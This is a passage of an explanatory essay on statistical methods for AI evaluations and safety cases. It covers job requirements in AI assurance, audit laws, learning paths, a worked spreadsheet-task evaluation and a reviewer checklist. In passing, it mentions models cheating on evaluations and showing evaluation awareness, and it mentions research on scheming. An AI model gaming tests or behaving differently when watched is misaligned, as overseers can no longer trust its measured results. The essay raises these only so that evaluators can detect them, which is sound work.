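A third view is that numbers make these judgements look more scientific than they are. Kasirzadeh, who focused on the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, found that its quantitative thresholds for catastrophic events lacked rigorous justification. She also found that red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, has fundamental limitations. The 1993 papers support part of this objection. If a safety case gives a model a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster, that figure cannot have come from testing, and readers have reason to ask where it did come from.

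But the limits come from probability theory. Without the calculations, it would be hard to see that 3 billion hours of testing are needed, that four assumptions held at 90% may leave only 60% confidence in the argument, or that extra tests can fail to reduce a doubt. Nobody needs to know the true probability of a disaster to get these results. A developer who refuses to use numbers can also hide a weak argument behind phrases such as "high confidence", which one reader may take to mean 80% and another 99.9%.

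An assurance team can use rough probabilities to find the weakest part of its argument and to reject claims that the evidence could never support. When it publishes an overall figure, it should show how the figure changes under other reasonable inputs. If the decision to deploy depends on whether confidence in one assumption is 90% or 95%, and nobody can justify either number, the company would do better to restrict the agent or find new evidence about that assumption.

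## Which roles use these skills, and how to learn and check them

Few people can do every step from designing a test to defending a safety claim, so organizations divide the work among staff with different backgrounds.

### Who does which part of the work

Government institutes test new models and develop methods for other evaluators. Luettgau and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed Bayesian modelling to build their multilevel framework. The projects on AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page also include transcript analysis and elicitation, which require experience with language models.

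Independent evaluators such as METR assess models that other organizations have built. METR's job advertisement for *Member of Technical Staff, Research* lists time horizons and randomized trials of open-source developers' productivity as examples of past work. Measuring time horizons required people who could fit a curve to pass-or-fail results and people who could tell a model's real failures from faults in the test.

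Safety teams at AI developers study their company's models and build the filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified mainly used software engineering and knowledge of how models learn hidden answers.

Universities are well placed to test the methods themselves. Laurence Aitchison of Bristol and Desi Ivanova of Oxford worked with Bowyer on the study that showed how often common error bars miss the true accuracy. That study mainly required skill in simulation.

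Auditors check a system or an organization against a standard. The UK government gives the example of the British Standards Institution, which examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that a system performs as intended. It measures bias with methods from the international standard ISO/IEC 24027, so its auditors need to apply a fixed procedure consistently.

### What seven job advertisements require

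Seven advertisements from five employers give a rough idea of what these organizations want. Four opened or closed between February and June 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* on its Model Transparency team and a *Research Assistant* on a team that studies how AI influences people. NIST advertised for a statistician to work on generative AI, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advertised for a research scientist. The others are the METR post, OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness* and the King's College London post on activation probes.

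| Post | Statistics | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, statistician | Must have a PhD in statistics or a related field, and experience with Bayesian modelling and Markov chain sampling | Must be familiar with them |
| AI Security Institute, research assistant | Must have strong knowledge of advanced methods, such as multilevel models | Must know how developers train and evaluate them; fine-tuning experience is a bonus |
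| OpenAI, data scientist | Must be strong in experiments or causal inference, and able to calibrate classifiers and set their thresholds | No hands-on research requirement |
| King's College London, researcher | Conformal inference and robustness verification are examples of a suitable record | Interpretability is another example |
| AI Security Institute, Model Transparency scientist | No named method | Must have hands-on research experience; interpretability is a bonus |
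| NIST, CAISI scientist | No named method | Must have advanced technical understanding and experience of evaluating AI systems |
| METR, researcher | No named method, but must notice subtle flaws in a study's method | Must know how research on the most advanced models succeeds and fails |

Three of the seven posts require specific statistical skills, and none formally requires both advanced statistics and hands-on research with language models. The King's College London post comes closest, but its formal criteria are general, such as a PhD, publications and programming skills. AISI wants its Model Transparency scientists to "poke holes in safety claims", and they may review developers' safety cases before deployment decisions. That work needs both backgrounds, though the advertisement mentions no statistical method.

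Employers also differ on formal qualifications. The NIST statistician needs a doctorate, whereas applicants for the CAISI post can qualify only through experience. Apollo Research welcomes self-taught candidates for its *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* post. For its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* post, it accepts several quantitative backgrounds, including applied statistics and statistical physics. METR's hiring process may include a coding test, take-home work and a trial of about two days in the office, according to its *Careers* page.

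Three in seven is 43%, but even if these posts were a random sample of all such jobs, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from 10% to 82%. They aren't a random sample, and two employers account for four of them. None is at an audit firm. Advertisements describe an ideal applicant, and AISI encourages people to apply even if they are unsure whether they meet the criteria. The sample therefore can't show how common each requirement is, whom the employers hired or how long the posts stayed open. Pay runs from £45,031–£63,350 at King's College London to $347,000–$400,000 at OpenAI, but a pay gap between a university and a technology company is weak evidence of which skills are scarce.

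### Evidence of a shortage

The best evidence of a skills shortage in Britain is the government's September 2025 roadmap. The government estimates that AI assurance employs 12,500 people. Firms, especially small ones, report trouble recruiting and keeping skilled staff. This evidence does not show that the missing skill is statistics. Research with the Alan Turing Institute on AI auditors found that every audit role needs knowledge of risks, regulation and ethics, as well as expertise in particular sectors. Only technical assessment roles need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Firms mostly train auditors themselves because relevant courses are expensive and of little practical use.

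The government promised an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium to develop the profession. *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, from BCS, the professional body for computing, lists a code of ethics and a skills framework among the consortium's tasks. BCS was chairing the consortium by September 2026, according to techUK's *One year on*. The skills framework should clarify how much statistics an assurance professional needs. The national accreditation body, UKAS, is working on accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems. This mostly requires people who can examine an organization's policies and procedures.

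*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the trade association techUK, reports that investors now require assurance evidence and that insurers consider it when deciding on coverage. Demand from investors and insurers could create more work than any single law. However, techUK represents companies that would benefit from a larger market, and a buyer may accept a certificate without any statistical analysis behind it.

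### What the Illinois audit law adds

Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

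The direct demand for auditors will be small at first. The audit duty applies only to "large frontier developers", which use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* estimates that this covers only a handful of companies. If there were six such companies and each audit took ten people, the law would create work for 60 people, perhaps including a few statisticians.

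People disagree about whether enough qualified auditors exist. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certifications. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist.

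Both sides have a point, because the audit combines two kinds of work. An accounting firm can check whether a developer followed its own procedures and kept records. If the developer's safety framework relies on a claim that a model falls below a risk threshold, someone also has to judge whether the test results support that claim. A lenient auditor could skip that judgement and approve a developer that carefully followed a weak framework. The law creates demand for audits, but how much statistical work they involve will depend on how auditors and regulators interpret it.

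American government job notices are weak evidence of scarcity. NIST advertised the CAISI post under special hiring rules for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", but NIST's *Mathematical Statistician* (2026) contains the same sentence. The sentence gives the legal basis for faster hiring and does not report how many people applied. Better evidence would be the number of qualified applicants per post, how long posts stay vacant, or pay that rises faster than for similar jobs elsewhere.

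### Where each reader should start

A statistician who is new to language models should begin by watching how the data arise:

1. Send the same prompt to a model 20 times at two temperatures. Then run a small open model with the right chat template and with a wrong one, and compare the answers.
2. Run an existing evaluation in Inspect, AISI's testing tool. Lower the token budget and find the runs in the logs that stopped early.
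3. Read at least 50 transcripts, including successes, and write down why each run ended as it did before looking at the grade. An earlier METR advertisement mentions that its researchers read many agent transcripts.
4. Give a model tools, improve its prompt on one set of tasks, and measure the gain on another.
5. Study published cases of cheating and evaluation awareness, then look for both in the transcripts.

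A language model engineer who is new to statistics already knows most of this and should start with the numbers:

1. Write down the estimand of a familiar benchmark. Then choose a true success rate of 30%, simulate ten runs thousands of times, and count how often each kind of interval contains 30%. The normal approximation should do so about 84% of the time.
2. Learn how to handle repeated runs and compare two models on the same items. Miller's paper is a good introduction, and the paper by Bowyer and colleagues explains when his formulas fail.
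3. Label some outputs by hand, estimate an autograder's sensitivity and specificity, and correct a pass rate.
4. Practise updating a Beta prior before moving on to multilevel models. Simulate results from each prior before fitting anything.
5. Learn the rule of three, calibration and expected loss, which connect a rate to a decision.

Readers who want to do original research can look for a mentor through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. One of its mentors is AISI's head of evaluation science, whose interests, according to MATS's page *Cozmin Ududec (Coz)*, include statistical models that predict a language model's performance from characteristics of the model and the task. AISI counts taking part in such programmes in favour of Model Transparency applicants but does not require it.

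### A practice project

One small evaluation can exercise most of these skills:

1. Write a claim, such as "with this prompt, the model solves more than half of spreadsheet tasks of this kind". Define a correct answer and decide how to count refusals and truncated answers.
2. Collect 50 tasks from several sources. Use ten to adjust the prompt and keep 40 for the final test.
3. Run the model five times on each of the 40 tasks. Record the model version, the settings and the reason each run stopped.
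4. Grade all 200 answers automatically. Then label 30 random passes and 30 random failures by hand, without seeing the automatic grade, and ask a second person to label some of the same answers.
5. Fit a flat model, with one success rate for every run, and a multilevel model, with a separate effect for each task. General statistical software is enough, though HiBayES can read Inspect's logs directly.
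6. Compare both models with the data, and write a one-page claim with its limits.

Suppose the automatic grader passes 120 of the 200 answers, or 60%, and the within-item correlation is 0.6. The flat model treats the runs as independent and gives a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%, which supports the claim. A multilevel model estimating performance on new tasks of the same kind would give roughly 47% to 73%, which doesn't support it.

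Counting the tasks on which all five runs agree shows which model fits. If every task had the same 60% success rate, we would expect three or four such tasks out of 40. A beta-binomial model with the same average rate and a correlation of 0.6 predicts about 24. If the count is close to 24, the single-rate model is wrong.

The hand labels then change the estimate. Suppose 27 of the 30 passes were correct, and so were 2 of the 30 failures. The corrected success rate is

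0.60 × 27/30 + 0.40 × 2/30 ≈ 0.57

If the labelling errors are independent, they add a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points. Combined with the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, this gives a 95% interval of about 44% to 69%. The one-page claim might then read:

> On spreadsheet tasks like these 40, this version of the model solves an estimated 57% with the stated prompt (95% interval 44% to 69%). The probability that it solves more than half is about 85%, so the test does not settle the original claim. The tasks came from public tutorials, which the model may have seen in training. One person labelled most of the answers. The result does not apply to longer tasks, other prompts or later versions of the model.

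Running the same tasks more often would hardly narrow the interval, since even unlimited runs would only reduce the standard error (before the grading correction) from 6.4 points to 6.0. Adding new tasks and more hand labels would narrow it much more.

### What a reviewer should check

The reviewer should see the plan, the logs and the code as well as the page. As a rule of thumb, the two kinds of reader tend to make different mistakes:

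| Question for the author | Typical fault | More likely author |
|---|---|---|
| Does the claim match the estimand? | Presents a score on 40 tasks as ability on all spreadsheet work | Engineer |
| When did you fix the threshold and the exclusions? | Drops awkward runs after seeing the result | Engineer |
| Which tasks did you use to tune the prompt? | Tunes on the final test | Engineer |
| How do the intervals allow for repeated runs? | Counts 200 runs as 200 independent results | Engineer |
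| What did the transcripts show? | Analyses only the pass-or-fail column | Statistician |
| Why did each run stop? | Treats refusals and truncated answers as lack of ability | Statistician |
| Why did you choose these settings? | Accepts defaults that don't suit the claim | Statistician |
| Does the fitted model reproduce the data? | Checks convergence but not fit | Statistician |
| How accurate is the grader? | Trusts the autograder, or a single person's labels | Either |
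| What result would have changed your conclusion? | Writes a claim that no result could have contradicted | Either |

The reviewer should also pick about ten runs at random and follow each from the raw transcript to the final table. This often takes less time than checking the statistical code, and it can reveal mislabelled answers and missing runs that a code check would not.

### Whether other skills matter more

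Many serious faults in published evaluations came from the tests themselves. Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified and misconfigured prompts in AISI's July cyber test made results hard to interpret, and later analysis could not fully fix them. Some employers put other expertise first for this reason. OpenAI strongly prefers a data scientist with cybersecurity experience, because attackers change their behaviour to get around filters and a statistician without that experience might build a model that fits only past attacks.

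There is an especially strong case for putting experimental design first, but it overlaps with probabilistic modelling. For example, choosing between 40 tasks with five runs each and 200 tasks with one run each requires knowing how much of the variance is between tasks and how much is between runs of the same task. Domain knowledge is harder to replace, because only someone who understands a client's network can say which machines the security agent might damage or what could realistically lead it to act outside its scope.

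Advanced methods can also go unused. On the funding website Manifund, Aitchison and Ivanova proposed a Bayesian model that would infer a language model's hidden abilities from patterns in its answers. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda gave the project $18,500 but worried that evaluators were less likely to adopt a highly technical method. He thought convincing evidence, good explanations and usable software would help adoption most. Aitchison replied that the method had several uses and that at least one should catch on. A later commenter asked whether the project had produced results.

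Nanda's concern is reasonable, given how little multilevel models changed the results on benchmarks with thousands of items. Most evaluation teams would probably gain more if everyone understood repeated runs, paired comparisons and grader errors than if one person had an elaborate model the others couldn't check. A specialist is more valuable when data are scarce, groups differ or failures are rare.

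### How much of this analysis AI systems do

AI agents already do some of this work. The AI Security Institute requires its Model Transparency staff to supervise AI agents and check the quality of their work, and Apollo describes plans, under its *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* role, to automate much of the design, running and analysis of evaluations. Neither employer says how much of the work agents do now. For its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* role, Apollo values strong software engineering skills because they correlate with effective work "even in an era of AI agents".

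Agents are likely to take over the tasks that people can check quickly, such as writing analysis scripts, fitting standard models and labelling transcripts for a first review. Design seems harder to hand over. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in late 2026, its staff judged none of the designs useful. That was one test with one group of judges, and models are improving quickly, so it is weak evidence about the next few years.

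For now, someone who delegates the analysis still needs enough statistics to catch a mistake. A good way to check the agent's code is to run it on simulated data with a known answer. In the practice project, the evaluator could simulate many datasets of 40 tasks with five runs each, a true success rate of 60%, and a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same task. If the agent had treated the runs as independent, its 95% intervals would contain the true rate only about 71% of the time, even though the code ran without errors.
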